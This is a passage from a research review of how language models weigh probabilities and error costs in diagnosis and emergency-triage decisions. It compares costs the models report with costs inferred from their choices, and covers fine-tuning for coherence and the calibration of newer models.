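In the worked example, suppose the true probability is 0.25 instead of the 0.3 the model reported. The three options then cost 0.75, 1.0 and 0.5, so the forecast is that the model will still defer and the prompt will have no benefit. But if the prompt also raises the cost of deferring to 1, diagnosing illness has the lowest cost, at 0.75. The same mechanism may explain why the correlation was negative. If a model always defers because deferring costs almost nothing, no probability should change its choices, so the forecast benefit is close to zero.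 Yet a prompt that makes the model decisive can change the most in these cases.

In another version of the prompt, the researchers supplied the model's own estimate from the separate conversation. This added no outside information about the patient, yet the inferred costs again changed substantially. The presence of a probability therefore seems to matter, not only its value. The words "has been estimated" may lead a model to respond as if someone has already assessed the patient and now wants a decision, although the experiment did not test this.

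In the terms of algorithmic recourse, the forecast changed the belief and held the costs fixed, but the action changed both. Karimi and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 makes the absence of such side effects a condition for acting safely on a counterfactual. However, the causal structure here probably differs from the loan example, in which salary itself affects savings. The costs shifted even when the supplied probability was one the model had already given, which suggests that the prompt affects the costs directly rather than through the belief. If so, a better estimate of the belief would not have improved the forecast.

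Stating costs can have the opposite side effect of changing the probabilities a model reports. When researchers asked for the same probability twice using the standard prompt, the answers typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11. When one of the prompts also stated costs, the difference was 0.11 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 0.14 with minimal reasoning, 0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.22 for Llama. The cost of an error does not affect whether a patient is ill, so a consistent decision-maker would give the same probability either way.

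*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, tested on 20 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and education. When the models answered without reasoning first, stating the payoffs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer.

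The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples containing each model's original probability and the option with the lowest expected cost. This reduced the excess shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. When the examples also included the calculation, three of the models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions, as long as the prompt described the payoffs in a way used in training. When the prompt used a kind of description left out of training, such as insurance or betting, three of the models did worse than copies without the fine-tuning that were told to reason step by step.

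This training changes the weights, but it teaches the model to apply whichever costs the prompt states rather than any particular costs, so it makes an input intervention more reliable. It doesn't by itself teach a model to detect when the prompt omits a cost. Before training, models that answered directly were right about which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Separate training on incomplete prompts raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

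### Reported costs and inferred costs

Asking a model for its costs would be much easier than inferring them from hundreds of choices. The table shows how often the models in the diagnosis study chose the lowest-cost option, according to the costs they reported and according to the costs inferred from their choices. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own probability to the prompt and inferred the costs again.

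| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All the models overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with what their choices implied. Describing a specific patient before asking for the costs changed the figure little for GPT-5 with high reasoning, raised it to 60.4% for Llama, and lowered it to 32.4% for DeepSeek.

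The comparison favors the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. A high score can also be easy to get. If a model defers on almost every patient, setting the cost of deferring close to zero reproduces almost all of its choices. On the diabetes task, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of the decisions GPT-5 made with minimal reasoning, and the reported costs matched none. One would expect this result from a model that nearly always defers but reports a high cost for deferring.

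The wording of the question may partly explain the mismatch. The researchers asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model was using. A person could sincerely say that a missed diagnosis should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not act that way. The result shows that an operator cannot rely on such answers to predict a model's choices, but it is weaker evidence that models misdescribe their own objectives.

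### Whether the reported probabilities are the right ones

Every inferred cost depends on the probability the model reported. Leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses illness whenever it reports a probability of at least 0.2 appears to treat a false negative as four times as costly as a false positive. But if it actually acts on a probability of 0.5 when it reports 0.2, it weighs the two errors equally. An observer who trusted the report would then try to correct the model's costs, even though its only error was understating the risk.

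*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* directly tested whether a reported probability captured all the model's information about a patient. If it did, also knowing the model's decision would not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried additional information. Using it reduced squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models, although the gains varied widely between tasks and were close to zero in several. The reported probabilities were therefore incomplete, though only slightly so for the stronger models.

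The diagnosis study included several checks on this problem. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the inferred cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. These two checks cover random error, but they would not detect reported probabilities that are consistently lower than those used in the model's decisions. Using probabilities from prompts that also stated the costs changed the median ratio of false negatives to false positives by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models, but by 0.59 for Llama.

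The tasks are also much simpler than medical practice. A model is given a short list of findings and makes one choice, whereas a doctor facing the fever task would take the child's temperature. The cost of each error is also the same for every patient.

### Newer models

The four models in the diagnosis study date from 2025, and later ones follow stated costs more closely. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked six models whether patients should go to an emergency department, using 1,248 case descriptions and three levels of reasoning per model. The prompts stated ratios between the cost of a missed emergency and that of an unnecessary visit, from 1:100 to 100:1. With only two options, the model should recommend a visit when

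p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

At a ratio of 10:1, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so when it reasoned. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly adjusted. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini caught about 50% more emergencies when the prompt made a missed one five or ten times as costly, without recommending more unnecessary visits.

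Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement over the diagnosis study. The emergency prompts offered no way to defer, and they told the model to minimize expected cost, whereas the earlier prompts only asked it to consider the costs.

A model can also apply the stated costs exactly and still make the wrong decisions if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as they were for most models in this study. Suppose a model reports a 5% risk for a group of patients of whom 15% need emergency care. At a ratio of 10:1, the threshold for referral is 9%, so the model wrongly sends them home. A ratio of 20:1 would lower the threshold to 4.8%, and the model would refer them. The study suggests using cases that clinicians have already reviewed to choose a ratio that corrects for such errors. This changes the objective to compensate for a mistaken belief, so the ratio needs checking again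 whenever the model changes. A later version that correctly reported 15% would not need the higher ratio, and would send too many low-risk patients to hospital if the prompt still stated it.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides better support for using reported probabilities. Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases involving kidney disease, the party game Werewolf or the results of social science experiments. For the strongest models, a single reported probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers. GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to the decision thresholds called for by the prompts, whether they stated the threshold itself, the costs of errors or the terms of a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

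None of these later experiments gave a model the true probability and measured how its costs changed, so they don't show whether newer models also become less willing to defer when a prompt contains a probability.
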